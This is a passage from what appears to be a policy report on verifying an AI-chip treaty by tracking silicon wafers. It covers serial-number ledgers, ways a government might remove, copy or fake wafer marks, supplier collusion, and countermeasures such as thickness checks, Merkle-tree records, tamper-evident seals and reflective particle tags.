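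Serial numbers give inspectors some chance of finding old wafers. If suppliers have kept their shipping files, the verifier can ask for the serial numbers of the wafers sent to each fab over the previous few years. The fab would have to match them with its records of starts, scrap and stock. The list would identify which wafers the fab had never accounted for, whereas with only bulk totals, the fab could blame any difference on poor bookkeeping long ago. The method would work less well for older wafers, especially at fabs that skipped the first reading and never linked the supplier's number to their own.

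The government would have to bring even a well-hidden stockpile of blank wafers to a fab to make chips from it. At a declared fab, the wafers' numbers would either be missing from the ledger or be ones the fab had already reported as used. Inspectors would notice this only if they read the marks, so a stockpile makes it more important to read them at wafer start.

### Test wafers and unreadable marks

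Fabs process some wafers only to test their machines, and may have these test wafers reclaimed and marked again several times. The ledger would show these wafers moving between stock, production and reclaim for months or years, and a fab could try to hide diverted wafers among them.

A fab should still have its test wafers, whereas it can't reassemble a wafer it has cut into chips. The verifier could ask to see a random sample of the wafers listed as test wafers, and any that had secretly been made into AI processors would be missing. The fab could claim that it had worn out the missing wafers and thrown them away, so it would have to keep worn-out wafers too. Inspectors could also measure thickness. Each polish makes a wafer thinner, so a wafer that was supposedly on its fifth round of reclaiming but still had its full thickness would need an explanation.

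Unreadable marks can be as numerous as the diverted wafers an inspector is looking for. If a fab fails to read one mark in a thousand, 100 of every 100,000 wafers will lack a readable number, as many as were missing in the example. The ledger would have to distinguish these unreadable wafers from missing ones. A fab could set aside each unreadable wafer for an inspector, who might recover the number with better lighting or from the line of text beside the symbol. If the number couldn't be recovered, the verifier could assign the wafer a new one and record which missing number it probably replaced.

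Misread numbers should cause much less trouble, even at fabs that still read text instead of T7 symbols. If one in a thousand text readings were wrong, 100,000 readings would include 100 errors. The check characters would miss one or two of these, and a comparison with the supplier's list would probably catch those.

These errors limit how small a theft the ledger could detect. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that tracking chips from fabrication onwards does not stop working at any particular quantity, though they accept that a smaller quantity is easier to steal. For wafers this is too optimistic. If honest mistakes leave about 50 wafers a month unexplained at a large fab, a government that takes five more will probably get away with it. The verifier could reduce this margin by investigating every case, but each investigation would take time and annoy the operators of an honest fab.

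### What a fab would have to reveal

A complete ledger would contain information that chip companies guard closely. A competitor who saw it could work out how many wafers a fab starts each month, where it buys them, how many it ruins and how long production takes. A wafer supplier could see how much business its rivals had. Governments might worry that the ledger would reveal how much silicon went to fabs that make military chips.

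Much of what companies most want to protect does not need to be in the ledger. The verifier could follow a wafer without knowing its circuit, the customer, the machine settings or the test results. The verifier's staff might see all the numbers, while member governments saw only the balance for each fab and a list of unresolved cases. A fab could also withhold the details at first and file a cryptographic commitment, a short code that would later let the verifier check that the fab had not changed its records.

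*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) recommends neutral third-party verifiers and privacy-preserving data sharing. It deals with chip tampering, not with how many wafers a fab uses, but an organisation that fabs trusted with evidence about their manufacturing could probably also keep a list of serial numbers.

Past treaties give some grounds for optimism. Baker notes that nearly all states agreed to disclose the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and the United States and the Soviet Union even told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. But he thinks states are less willing to accept burdensome verification for AI, because they currently give AI a lower priority than nuclear weapons. The ledger would be cheap to run, so states would probably object mainly to the secrets it exposed.

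### Declared and undeclared fabs

Nuclear verification treats declared and undeclared sites separately. Inspectors check the state's accounts at declared sites with measurements, seals and cameras, but they need other sources of information to find undeclared sites. Baker and colleagues divide the verification of AI agreements the same way, with one set of checks for the computing that states report and another for computing they might be hiding.

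Accounts at declared sites have rarely led the IAEA to hidden ones. Baker lists four states where the IAEA investigated facilities that turned out to be undeclared nuclear sites, and its ordinary procedures did not provide the main lead in any of them. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, it acted mainly or entirely on tips from intelligence agencies. In Iraq, the UN Security Council gave it exceptional powers after the Gulf War.

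Documents were still useful once the IAEA had a suspicion. Syria claimed some material was for shielding radiation therapy rooms in hospitals, but the shipping documents listed its use as acid filtration. A wafer ledger could help in the same way. If a company said it had bought 5,000 wafers for solar cell research, inspectors could ask to see the wafers with the serial numbers recorded for that purchase.

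Inspectors would also need the right to visit undeclared buildings. Under comprehensive safeguards agreements, the IAEA can demand a special inspection, but it rarely does so without credible evidence of a violation. The Additional Protocols made it much easier to visit suspicious sites. A treaty with a ledger but no such right would have the same weakness that nuclear safeguards had before those protocols.

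Hidden fabs may be a minor danger for now. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a covert fab for frontier AI chips infeasible today because it would be too large and complex, and they expect this to remain true for some years. Scher and Thiergart also think a secret chip supply chain would be very difficult to build.

The ledger might be better at detecting a hidden fab than the nuclear record suggests. Seven boxes of wafers could easily go missing, but no government would spend billions of dollars on a secret fab to process so few. A fab that started just 1,000 wafers a month would use 12,000 a year. If all the suppliers reported honestly, a gap of that size would stand out even among millions of entries, and the ledger would show who had last held the wafers.

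The government could avoid leaving such a gap by also hiding a wafer plant, or by stockpiling wafers before the treaty. The ledger would then have no record of the wafers, and nobody in the hidden fab would report their marks to an inspector. The verifier would have to rely on satellite images, informants and intelligence agencies to find the fab.

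## Removing, copying and replacing marks

A wafer ledger works only if each serial number stays on the wafer the supplier first marked with it. A government that wanted to hide wafers could grind off their marks, engrave new ones, or put a diverted wafer's number on a cheap substitute. Companies already strip, polish and mark used wafers commercially, so their published practices give a fair idea of what a cheating government could do and what evidence it would leave.

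### What reclaiming does to a mark

Fabs use some wafers only to test and monitor their machines. *RS Technologies Co., Ltd* (Sato, 2023), an analyst's report on a Japanese reclaim company, puts these at about 20% of the wafers that enter production lines. About 80% of these test wafers are reclaimed, and reclaimed wafers cost around 25% less than new ones. A fab that takes in 50,000 wafers a month would therefore handle about 8,000 reclaimed wafers a month.

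*The move to 300-mm wafers* (Jensch and Thomson, 1998) describes how a reclaim company sorts used wafers by the films on them, strips the films with chemicals, sorts the wafers again by thickness, and then polishes and cleans them. Each round removes some silicon. Sato gives the thickness of a new 300 mm wafer as 775 micrometres, plus or minus 25, and reports that fabs can use test wafers down to about 630. That leaves 145 micrometres to remove over a wafer's life. RS Technologies can reclaim a wafer 20 to 30 times, so it must remove about 5 to 7 micrometres per round. Sato describes that number of rounds as around double the industry average, which implies that a typical competitor removes 10 to 15 micrometres per round.

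Some companies remove more. SVM's *Polishing & Reclaim* gives a limit of five rounds, while UniversityWafer's *Silicon Wafer Reclaiming Services* says the limit depends on the wafer's condition and next use.

The marks often survive when a used wafer is recovered. *Process for recovering substrates*, a patent from the 1990s, describes a method that removes 12 to 30 micrometres from a wafer per round. Most of that comes off the unmarked face, which the company polishes after turning the wafer over. The marked face loses less than 5 micrometres to grinding, and the marks are usually 20 to 50 micrometres deep, so in most cases they last until the wafer is too thin to use. The patent presents this as an advantage because fabs want to know a wafer's history to avoid contamination. According to the patent, earlier methods removed too much silicon to preserve the marks.

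This evidence comes from 150 and 200 mm wafers, which had marks on the front. For 300 mm wafers, the best source is M38, the specification for reclaimed wafers. SEMI's (2018) summary of M38 states that companies sometimes have to cut the supplier's mark again after one or more rounds of reclaiming, and that an appendix covers how to do it. Having to do this only sometimes is consistent with how little silicon each round removes. If RS Technologies took equal amounts off both faces, the back would lose 2.4 to 3.6 micrometres per round. A mark 58 micrometres deep would then take 16 to 24 rounds to disappear, though it would become hard to read before that. GINECHIP says that reclaiming typically removes or diminishes the original mark, but it sells re-marking and so has a commercial interest in that claim.

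### Removing a mark on purpose

To remove the mark, a cheat would have to take off far more silicon than an ordinary reclaim does. The equipment is not hard to find. SEMI's *Silicon Reclaim Wafer Market Forecast* counted 20 reclaim suppliers in the early 2010s, down from 29 in 2008. A verifier could monitor 20 companies, but it would also have to monitor advanced fabs, which all have suitable machines. Jensch and Thomson point out that the polishing fabs use to flatten each layer of a chip grew out of the reclaim business. They thought in-house reclaiming was a poor use of expensive equipment and cleanroom space, but that would not deter a government trying to hide AI chips.

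Cost would not be an obstacle either. A reclaimed wafer sells for less than a new one, so the price of a new wafer is a generous upper limit on the cost of stripping and polishing one. In 1998, when 300 mm wafers were new, Jensch and Thomson put their price at $1,000 to $1,500 each, and they have become much cheaper since. Even at $1,500 each, polishing the 157 wafers needed for 5,000 large AI chips, assuming half the dies are faulty, would cost less than $240,000.

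Grinding off a mark makes the wafer measurably thinner. New wafers within Sato's tolerance are 750 to 800 micrometres thick. Grinding away a mark 58 micrometres deep would leave even the thickest of them at 742 micrometres, too thin to pass as new. An inspector needs only a thickness gauge to check this. Removing only the silicon around the mark would leave a dip near the edge, which instruments that measure wafer flatness should find.

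Thousands of legitimate test wafers are thinner than 750 micrometres, so thinness alone is not suspicious, but a thin wafer that the ledger lists as new is. Removing a mark helps a cheat very little unless another mark replaces it. A wafer with no number would break the rules in a declared fab, and nobody would check it in a hidden one. The main benefit of removing a mark without replacing it is that inspectors who found the hidden fab could not use the mark to trace the wafer to a supplier or declared fab.

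### Cutting a new mark

The format of a supplier's mark is entirely public. SEMI sells the T7 specification to anyone for $187 (SEMI, 2022). Barcodesoft sells the standard lettering as a computer font, with a small program that calculates the check characters. It also offers a command-line tool that companies can use to generate T7 symbols in an automated process.

A customer without a laser can pay another company to mark the wafers. SVM's *Wafer Laser Marking Services* offers T7, M12 and M13 marks on wafers up to 300 mm across and calls them "comparable to major silicon wafer foundry marks". Pure Wafer's *Wafer Reclaim* combines grinding, polishing and optional laser marking in one service. GINECHIP advertises that it can remove old marks, give reclaimed wafers new identification, and mark up to 100 wafers an hour. At that speed, 157 wafers would take less than two hours. These are the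 vendors' own claims, but even a much slower machine would be fast enough.

Most of this trade is legitimate, and honest re-marking leaves records. GINECHIP says it photographs each wafer, cuts the new number and records it beside the old one. Supplier codes could also show an inspector that a wafer had been reworked, if reclaim companies always used their own. In SEMI's list, Pure Wafer has the code PW, RS Technologies has RX, and SVM has SV. But M38 provides for cutting the supplier's own mark again, so a wafer may legitimately have Siltronic's code in a mark that Siltronic never cut. A treaty would have to end that practice or require a record of every case.

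A new mark cut on a finished wafer has not been through the supplier's etching and polishing, so under a microscope it might show a rim or strain that the supplier's own marks lack. A reclaim company could reduce these traces by marking the wafer before its own etch and polish.

The best check on a new mark is to look up its number in the ledger. An invented number probably won't be there, even if its check characters are correct. To pass this check, a forger has to copy a number that the supplier issued for another wafer.

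### Why anyone would copy a number

A copied number lets two wafers share one entry in the ledger. This is of little use by itself, because the cheat must already have a second wafer that the verifier does not know about, and could send that wafer to a hidden fab without any number.

Copying a mark is useful for hiding the diversion of a good wafer. Suppose a fab receives 10,000 new wafers, diverts 100 of them, and copies their numbers onto 100 old test wafers, which it leaves in the stockroom. Item accounting would expose a simple swap, but it would not expose this one, because the count is right and every number is on the supplier's shipping list. Old wafers are easy to get, since 100 is little more than 1% of the reclaimed wafers that a large fab handles in a month.

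The substitutes are worse than the wafers they replace. According to Sato, fabs make their chips only on new wafers. *Process for recovering substrates* claims that its reclaimed wafers meet the quality standard for new ones, but that standard was for the chips of the 1990s. M38 includes a table for wafers used in "advanced device production", but the chip generations it lists, 180 and 130 nanometres, are more than twenty years old. Running the substitutes through a fab's most advanced processes would likely give poor results and might contaminate the machines, so the fab would probably leave them in stock, report them as scrap, or list them as test wafers.

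That gives inspectors two ways to find them without reading a duplicate. The first is to look for blanks that stay in stock too long. A fab that keeps 12,000 blanks and starts 50,000 a month should use each blank within a few weeks, so an inspector could pick numbers that have been on the shelf for three months and ask to watch the fab start those wafers next. The second is to measure thickness. A wafer that has lost 10 micrometres in one round of reclaiming usually still falls within the tolerance of 25 micrometres, but if the supplier measured each wafer and sent the result with the shipment, the inspector can compare each blank with its own earlier measurement, which is a much more precise test. A blank that measured 778 micrometres at the supplier's plant and now measures 766 is probably a different wafer.

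### The chance of finding a duplicate

The same number on two wafers is the direct evidence of copying. Inspectors don't need to see both wafers on the same day if they keep every reading in one list and check each new reading against it.

Suppose inspectors read each wafer with probability p, independently of all the others. They discover a copied pair only if they read both of its wafers, which has probability p². The chance that they miss the pair is 1 − p². If there are d such pairs, the chance that they miss all of them is (1 − p²)ᵈ, so the chance of catching at least one is

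1 − (1 − p²)ᵈ

If p is 10%, p² is only 1%, and a 95% chance of detection requires 299 pairs. This is the same number as in the ledger sampling example because each pair has the same 1% chance of detection as each wafer did there.

| Share of wafers read | Chance of catching 79 pairs | Pairs needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18% | 1,197 |
| 10% | 55% | 299 |
| 20% | 96% | 74 |
| 50% | Almost 100% | 11 |
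| 100% | 100% | 1 |

The 79 pairs in the table correspond to 5,000 large AI chips if every die works. Because the probability is squared, light sampling is very weak, but a moderate increase helps a lot. Doubling the share of wafers read from 10% to 20% raises the chance of detection from about even to nearly certain. Reading every wafer at wafer start would be better, and a large fab could easily spare the sorter time.

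The formula assumes that inspectors' chances of finding each pair are independent, but a fab could make them dependent by keeping its copies together. Seventy-nine wafers fit in four carriers. If the originals also travel in four carriers, and inspectors read whole carriers, they have only four pairs of carriers to find instead of 79 pairs of wafers. If they read 10% of wafers, the chance of detection falls from 55% to about 4%. Here too, inspectors should spread their readings over many carriers.

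It also assumes that inspectors can reach both wafers. More generally, if they read the substitute with probability p and the diverted wafer with probability q, the chance of catching one pair is pq. In an undeclared fab q is zero, so pq is zero, and the chance of catching any number of pairs is

1 − (1 − 0)ᵈ = 0

Reading every wafer in every declared fab would not reveal the substitution, because the substitute's number appears in the inspectors' list once, as it should, and the original is at a site they never visit. Back-grinding will eventually destroy the original's mark anyway.

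Searching for duplicate serial numbers therefore works against a fab that processes the diverted wafers on its own declared lines or sends them to another declared fab. It also works against a fab that brings in wafers from a secret stockpile and marks them with numbers copied from other wafers. If the diverted wafers go to a hidden fab, inspectors have to examine the substitute wafers instead.

A supplier may have reused a serial number, so a duplicate doesn't prove cheating. Inspectors would still want to know about each duplicate, and a ban on reuse would make innocent ones rare enough to investigate individually.

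### Wafers that were never in the ledger

A cheater can avoid forging marks by using wafers that were never in the ledger. These wafers may have no mark, or a normal mark that the supplier did not report. An inspector can spot an unmarked wafer by looking at its back, but has to look up an unreported number to find that it is missing from the ledger. Both kinds of wafer are easy to produce because the supplier only has to skip a step.

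Inside a declared fab, a sorter or an inspector could detect such wafers whenever their marks are read. The fab's own database is a weaker safeguard, because most machines would accept a false number typed in by hand. A treaty could make false entries harder by requiring a camera image of each wafer at the start, even when the mark is hard to read.

A wafer is easiest to lose between sawing and laser marking, when it does not yet have a number. Sato notes that one crystal gives several hundred wafers, so a supplier that failed to mark the wafers from one crystal in a year would have provided more than the 157 wafers needed for the 5,000 chips in the earlier example.

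The trade in used wafers is another source of substitutes. M38 covers wafers that reclaim companies buy from third parties as well as those that customers send in, and SEMI (2023) warns buyers to be careful with material whose heat treatment or contamination is unknown. Substitutes are easier to get in a market where wafers are sold without a full history. Under a treaty, each reclaim company would have to record the numbers on incoming wafers and account for any that arrived without a number.

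### False scrap reports

A fab can also report good wafers as broken. It needs a plausible excuse and something to show the inspector, but no laser. The people involved might be a shift manager and whoever looks after the scrap bins.

The verifier may be able to notice an unusual amount of scrap, depending on how wafers are normally lost. Suppose a fab scraps 1% of 50,000 wafers a month, or 500. If wafers broke independently, the monthly total would usually vary by about 22, the square root of 500, and an extra 79 would be noticeable because it is more than three times that. But machines often ruin a whole lot at once. If all the scrap came in lots of 25, the fab would lose about 20 lots a month, and the total would usually vary by between four and five lots, or about 112 wafers. The extra 79 would then be within the usual variation. Real fabs lie somewhere between these extremes, so scrap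 totals can give the verifier reason to investigate but are seldom conclusive.

The broken pieces are better evidence. If the fab must keep them, an inspector can find the fragment with the mark, check its number, and weigh the pieces. At 128 grams per wafer, 79 broken blanks should weigh about 10 kilograms, so a handful of marked fragments could not pass for all of them. To fake the evidence, a fab would have to break 79 substitute wafers marked with copied numbers, and an inspector could still detect the substitutes by measuring the thickness of the pieces.

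Finished wafers are harder to check, because a fab can remove the good chips and then claim that the wafer broke during testing or that all of its chips failed. An inspector would have to check that the remains are complete and that the chips on them are the kind the fab declared. Destroying scrap in front of an inspector prevents anyone from using it later, but doesn't prove that the scrap is the wafer identified on its label.

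### When the supplier takes part

Every check so far depends on the supplier providing an honest list. If the supplier works with the cheating government, the marks on the diverted wafers are genuine. The supplier cuts them on its usual machine, at the usual depth, with its own code and new serial numbers. Inspectors therefore find nothing wrong under a microscope and no duplicate marks.

The supplier can keep the extra wafers out of the ledger or report them as rejects. In the earlier example, it rejected 3,000 of 100,000 wafers for ordinary reasons. Reporting 3,100 rejects instead would free another 100 wafers, and an inspector could catch the lie only by asking for the rejected wafers or watching production.

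Such cooperation would be easiest where one owner controls several stages of the business. Sato describes a group of Chinese companies connected with RS Technologies. One of them, GRINM Semiconductor Materials (supplier code GR), makes new wafers. RS Technologies controls it through a joint venture in which a Chinese state-owned company initially held 49%. An affiliate in Shandong province, set up with help from a fund linked to the city government, began mass-producing reclaimed 300 mm wafers in 2022 and planned to add new ones from 2024. Sato attributes the ownership structure to the subsidies and tax advantages that China gives domestic firms. Nothing suggests that these companies have falsified wafers, but a company that both makes new wafers and reclaims old ones has most of what a cheat would need, including a good reason to store other suppliers' used wafers.

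Such a supplier may not be able to make wafers good enough for advanced chips. In 2023, GRINM Semiconductor's main customers made analog and power chips, which are less demanding. A government whose suppliers could not make such wafers would have to divert imported ones, and the foreign supplier's shipping list would again be an obstacle. This protection could weaken as domestic suppliers improve.

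### Known cases

A brief English-language search found no published case of stolen or relabelled silicon wafers. This is only weak evidence that such cases are rare, because companies have little reason to publicise them and a short search can easily miss a court record. There are examples in two related trades.

The first involves polysilicon, the purified silicon that wafer suppliers melt to grow crystals. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, two men began stealing polysilicon rods from a Mitsubishi plant in late 2008. They carried out several rods a day in reinforced backpacks and lunch pails, and soon rented a storage unit and then a warehouse to hold them. They took the rods fresh from the reactors, before the plant had cleaned and packed them, so the rods lacked the usual specification sheets. The thieves looked for a buyer online under false names and found a silicon company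 in Dallas. Two other men later pleaded guilty in the case.

The thieves took the material before it had any identification, which for wafers would be between sawing and laser marking. The rods could still be sold without their paperwork. A fab owned by a government that was cheating on the treaty would be even more willing to buy such material.

The second case involves finished chips. The owner of a California electronics company bought counterfeit chips from China and, according to ICE, the US immigration and customs agency, resold them without telling customers that they had been repainted or re-marked. Some ended up with defence contractors, including one batch that a subcontractor passed on to a main contractor. A judge sentenced the owner to 46 months in prison and ordered him to pay $144,000 in restitution. Printing on a chip's package is much easier to change than a pit in silicon,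 so the case is weak evidence of how hard wafers are to forge. But it shows that companies with strong reasons to care can accept a false mark and pass the chip along.

### Are the marks too weak to matter?

A sceptic could argue that the marks are nearly worthless against a government. The specification costs $187, ordinary companies sell the polishing and the marking, and a cheat needs few enough wafers to hide them among those legitimately scrapped. A colluding supplier could also provide wafers with genuine marks, and the marks are irrelevant if the wafers are processed in a fab that inspectors don't know about.

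The usual reply is that large-scale cheating requires many people, any of whom might talk, and many records that must all agree. If each participant independently had a 1% chance per year of revealing the secret, the chance of a leak would be about 10% a year with ten participants and 63% with 100. These figures are only illustrative, and a government that screened its staff and punished informers could lower them considerably.

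This reply is convincing for thousands of wafers but much less so for 79. A fab that diverts 79 wafers once may need only a few trusted engineers, and it has to falsify only one month's records. If it diverts 1,000 wafers every month, it needs a steady supply of substitutes, regular polishing and marking, false scrap or stock entries for each wafer, and matching histories in several databases. Each monthly inspection is another chance to find a mistake. But records are an obstacle only if someone compares them. If a verifier collected supplier lists and never checked them against wafers, the fab would have very little to falsify.

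The argument can also overstate the value of the marks. A hidden fab would employ many people, any of whom might reveal it, but that would be true even if wafers had no serial numbers. The marks add only the work of getting around them, such as forging substitutes or recruiting a supplier into the scheme. That work is considerable for a fab that diverts wafers from a foreign supplier, but a government that controls the supplier, the fab and the disposal of scrap may only need to leave the wafers from one crystal unmarked.

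## Making wafer identity harder to fake

A forger can copy a serial number because nothing ties the number to one particular piece of silicon, and a company can falsify a shipping list because it controls the computer that stores the list. Both problems have partial remedies, but engineers developed most of them for missiles, uranium cylinders and finished chips, and hardly anyone has tried them on wafers.

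### Records that a company cannot quietly change

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short value of fixed length, called a hash, which can be used to detect later changes to the file. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces a 32-byte hash. The same file always gives the same hash, changing one character gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash as the first. If a supplier publishes the hash of its shipping list in January and shows inspectors the list in June, the inspectors can recompute the hash to check whether the list has changed.

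With a single hash, inspectors need the whole list to check any part of it. A Merkle tree removes this requirement by hashing the entries separately and then combining the results in pairs. Suppose a supplier ships four wafers, whose entries in the list are A, B, C and D. Writing h for the hash function, it calculates

a = h(A), b = h(B), c = h(C), d = h(D)

p = h(a, b), q = h(c, d)

root = h(p, q)

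The supplier publishes only the root. Months later, an inspector finds wafer C in a fab and asks whether it was on the list. The supplier provides entry C and the values d and p. The inspector calculates c from the entry, combines it with d to get q, and combines p with q. If the result equals the published root, wafer C was on the list when the supplier published the root. If the supplier cannot provide values that lead to the root, it cannot prove that it ever listed the wafer.

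The proof stays short even for long lists. Four wafers require two extra values, and a million wafers require 20, or 640 bytes.

Serial numbers need a further precaution because they are short enough to guess. In the example, the inspector receives d, the hash of wafer D's entry. If that entry contained only a serial number with a known supplier code, a computer testing a billion numbers a second could try all 2.8 trillion possibilities in 47 minutes and identify wafer D. The supplier can prevent this by adding a long random number to each entry before hashing it, and revealing that number only when it reveals the entry.

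### From chip records to wafer records

Cankaya proposes that TSMC build such a tree from the identifiers of the chips it has made. The company would publish a new root whenever it added a batch, without disclosing the batch's size, and could show individual entries to inspectors with security clearance. The proposal is modeled on Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. The logs have recorded more than 2.5 billion certificates since 2013, and the owner of a website can search them for certificates that somebody else obtained in the site's name. A private list of chips or wafers would lack this advantage because only inspectors could search it.

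Cankaya wants TSMC to start soon, because a root published before a dispute is more credible than one published after people suspect the company of giving in to pressure. The same argument applies to wafers. If suppliers published roots for their past shipping files now, a government that stockpiled blank wafers during treaty negotiations could not later have a supplier delete those shipments from its records.

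In other ways, a wafer's identity is harder to protect than a chip's. It is very hard to change a chip's identifier to a chosen one, but cutting a chosen number into a wafer takes seconds. A Merkle proof shows only that the supplier issued a number, so a wafer with a forged copy of that number also passes the test.

A Merkle tree also cannot correct a list that was false from the start. Cankaya considers this threat somewhat contrived, because somebody would have had to make secret chips before governments wanted them and pressure TSMC without any outsider noticing. That is a fair point about chips TSMC has already made, but it is less reassuring once a treaty is in force, because a government would have a motive to cheat from the first day and might control the supplier that wrote the list.

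Digital signatures would record who made each statement. Cankaya describes a scheme in which every company that handles a chip signs the chip's identifier when passing it on. A supplier and a fab could do the same with each box of wafers, and neither could later deny what it had reported. Jayanna, the AMD engineer whose talk SEMI reported, would use signatures and hashes to connect design files, manufacturing data and the final silicon. The connection to the silicon is the weak part for a blank wafer, because it still depends on a mark that a laser can copy.

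SEMI introduced an authentication standard, T20, around 2010 to combat counterfeit chips. The manufacturer puts a code that is hard to guess on the product or its packaging, and a buyer sends the code to an authentication service, which confirms whether it is genuine. This check exposes invented codes, and the service may notice a copied one if several buyers ask about it. T20 is meant for goods on the open market, not blank wafers on their way to a fab, and it is unclear how many companies use it. Its most useful idea for a treaty is the unpredictable code, which a wafer supplier could adopt within the existing T7 format by choosing the eight characters of each wafer's number at random.

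### Sealed boxes

Someone could still swap wafers on the way from the supplier to the fab. To prevent this, inspectors could read the marks at the supplier's plant and then seal the box. A typical seal is a loop of cable that passes through the door and body of a container, with its ends joined in a small block.

The US Defense Nuclear Agency paid for extensive tests of such seals around 1990, and *Tagging RDT&E* (Hill, Dreasei and McCann, 1994) describes the results. One German design, VACOSS, sends pulses of light through an optical fibre up to eight times a second and records any pulse that does not arrive. It generally worked as the manufacturer promised, and the IAEA was already using it. But one seal's connectors corroded after exposure to rain and salt fog, and one of the two types of battery failed early. Seals in a dry warehouse would face much milder conditions than those at a missile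 base.

The contractor also designed a simpler seal without a battery. Its loop ends in a clear epoxy block containing reflective particles, whose random pattern identifies the seal. The Idaho National Engineering Laboratory tried to open the seal without leaving evidence and had not succeeded by the time of the report. These attempts are useful because a skilled thief may still defeat a seal that survives rain and rough handling.

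A seal protects only what was in the box when the inspector closed it, so it doesn't reveal a false list or a forged mark. An inspector also has to examine the box, since a thief could cut through the plastic wall and leave the seal intact. For the pits where manufacturers cast rocket motors, Hill and colleagues preferred two different kinds of seal, with video surveillance of both.

The number of boxes would be a serious problem. A fab that starts 50,000 wafers a month receives about 2,000 boxes a month, and the world's 300 mm fabs together receive about 400,000. The draft treaty gives a figure of about 23,000 for IAEA seals in nuclear facilities, which is less than a tenth of that. Sealing a random sample would not help much, because a thief can see which boxes have no seal. The verifier could reduce the work by sealing whole pallets or vehicles, and by sealing only shipments to fabs that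 can make AI chips.

### Readers and cameras that belong to the verifier

Inspectors gain little from a sealed box if the fab opens it and reads the marks with its own sorter, because the fab can override what the sorter records. The verifier could avoid this by installing its own sorters, one where wafers leave the supplier and another where they enter the fab's production line. Each would photograph every wafer, decode its number and sign the picture.

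One sorter at each end would be fast enough even for a large fab. Companies would also have less reason to object to this than to inspectors deeper inside the fab, because the back of a blank wafer reveals nothing about the circuits. Apparently no one has published a trial of this arrangement, but it would use machines that fabs already know well.

Cameras would have to watch the area around each sorter so that nobody could swap the wafers after their marks were read. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, discuss cameras for checking chips in data centres, and most of their precautions would suit a loading dock. The IAEA houses its cameras in tamper-evident containers. Avellar and Grunewald would also place each camera in view of another and give it a cryptographic certificate, so that inspectors could confirm which device had sent the pictures.

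Avellar and Grunewald's main worry about remote video inspections is that software could replace the live picture with a synthetic one that showed nothing wrong. One defence, which nuclear inspectors use, combines cameras with laser scanners that detect movement around the guarded items. A cheat would then have to deceive two kinds of sensor at once. Even with such safeguards, Avellar and Grunewald rate remote video inspections as less effective than visits in person.

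The arrangement works only for wafers that pass the readers. Twenty-five wafers weigh a little over three kilograms, so one person can carry a box of them through a side door. The verifier would have to watch the other entrances too, and still make unannounced inspections of wafers inside the fab.

### Tags for missiles

Seals and readers let an inspector keep track of which wafer is which, but they cannot re-establish a wafer's identity once someone has had a chance to swap it. Doing so requires a feature of the wafer itself that a forger cannot reproduce.

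The United States had a similar problem when it negotiated the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) with the Soviet Union. An earlier treaty had eliminated whole classes of missiles, so any such missile that inspectors found would have been a violation. START allowed each side to keep a limited number, so inspectors needed a way to tell a permitted missile from an extra one.

Sandia National Laboratories developed the reflective particle tag for this purpose. It is a patch of clear plastic containing thousands of tiny flakes of hematite, a shiny iron mineral. An inspector applies the mixture to the missile and lets it harden, leaving the flakes at random angles. Lighting the tag from different sides then produces different patterns of bright spots. Smartt, Sinclair and colleagues (2014) explain in *Non-Contact Handheld Reader for Reflective Particle Tags* that the standard reader detects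 only flakes within about one degree of the right angle. A forger would therefore have to reproduce the tilt of each flake as well as its position.

*Reflective Particle Tag for Arms Control and Safeguards Authentication* (Gonzales, Wang and colleagues, 2009) tested whether software could recognise the tags. The team used 4,932 pictures of 244 tags, lit from four directions, and made about 1.2 million comparisons. When two pictures showed the same tag in the same light, an average of 45% of the features matched. For all other pairs, the average was 0.02%. The lowest score for a true match was 3.28%, which was due to poor focus, and the highest for a false match was 0.46%. Any threshold between those two scores separated every true match from every false one.

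This is a very good result, but it does not prove errors are as rare as a treaty might require. The test included 1,005 true matches, and a system that wrongly rejected 0.3% of genuine tags would still have about a 5% chance of accepting all of them. At a fab that starts 50,000 wafers a month, that error rate would cause 150 false alarms a month. Hill and colleagues describe a reader whose designers set the threshold so that fewer than one comparison in a million would go wrong in either direction. Gonzales and colleagues also did not test deliberate forgeries, and their software could not yet detect a change to a small part of a tag.

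Fabs could not use these tags on wafers, since the plastic would burn in a furnace and contaminate the equipment. The tags would work on shipping boxes, and Smartt and colleagues have built a handheld reader that does not need to touch the tag. In a small test with two tags, between 8% and 36% of the features matched for the right tag, and almost none matched for the wrong one.

Hill and colleagues also assessed methods that add nothing to the object. An ultrasonic scanner could recognise a missile casing by the random structure of its material. It rarely confused two casings, but it too often failed to recognise one it had already scanned, because the reading depended on the scanner's exact position. In another method, microvideography, an inspector compares magnified pictures of a printed label or similar mark. An inspector would do something similar with laser dots on a wafer. Their assessment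 of microvideography was limited, but they found the method promising for inventories. They recommended replacing the inspector's judgement with an objective comparison, because some labels differed only very subtly.

American planners also considered ordinary serial numbers. A 1991 assessment for the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe concluded that tracking manufacturers' numbers could significantly help verify the destruction of military equipment. Another report that year recommended using the numbers for most equipment and tags for combat aircraft and attack helicopters. It said negotiators were unlikely to get either system accepted in the next round of talks.

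### Uranium cylinders and engine parts

Enrichment plants receive uranium hexafluoride in large steel cylinders. The cylinders have nameplates with serial numbers, but the industry had no standard format for the numbers until WNTI's *UF6 Cylinder Numbering* (2026) recommended one. Wafers are well ahead here, since the T7 format has been in use for years.

Inspectors can also recognise a cylinder without reading its nameplate. *Laser based Monitoring of UF6 cylinders* (2009) describes a laser scanner that records the microscopic relief of the cylinder's steel surface. An inspector first uses a portable unit to scan the cylinders that the plant expects to use over the coming months. A fixed unit in a corridor then identifies each cylinder as it passes, without an inspector present, while video cameras record the movement. The surface patterns remain recognisable under extreme environmental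 conditions. *Automatic laser-based identification for UF6 cylinders* (Ruggeri, Boström and colleagues, 2011) evaluates the system on several years of data, including a full year of field tests at a working facility.

A wafer treaty could use the same arrangement, with one scan at the supplier and another at the fab. But the polished back of a wafer has much less relief than a steel cylinder, so success with cylinders doesn't show that the method would work on silicon.

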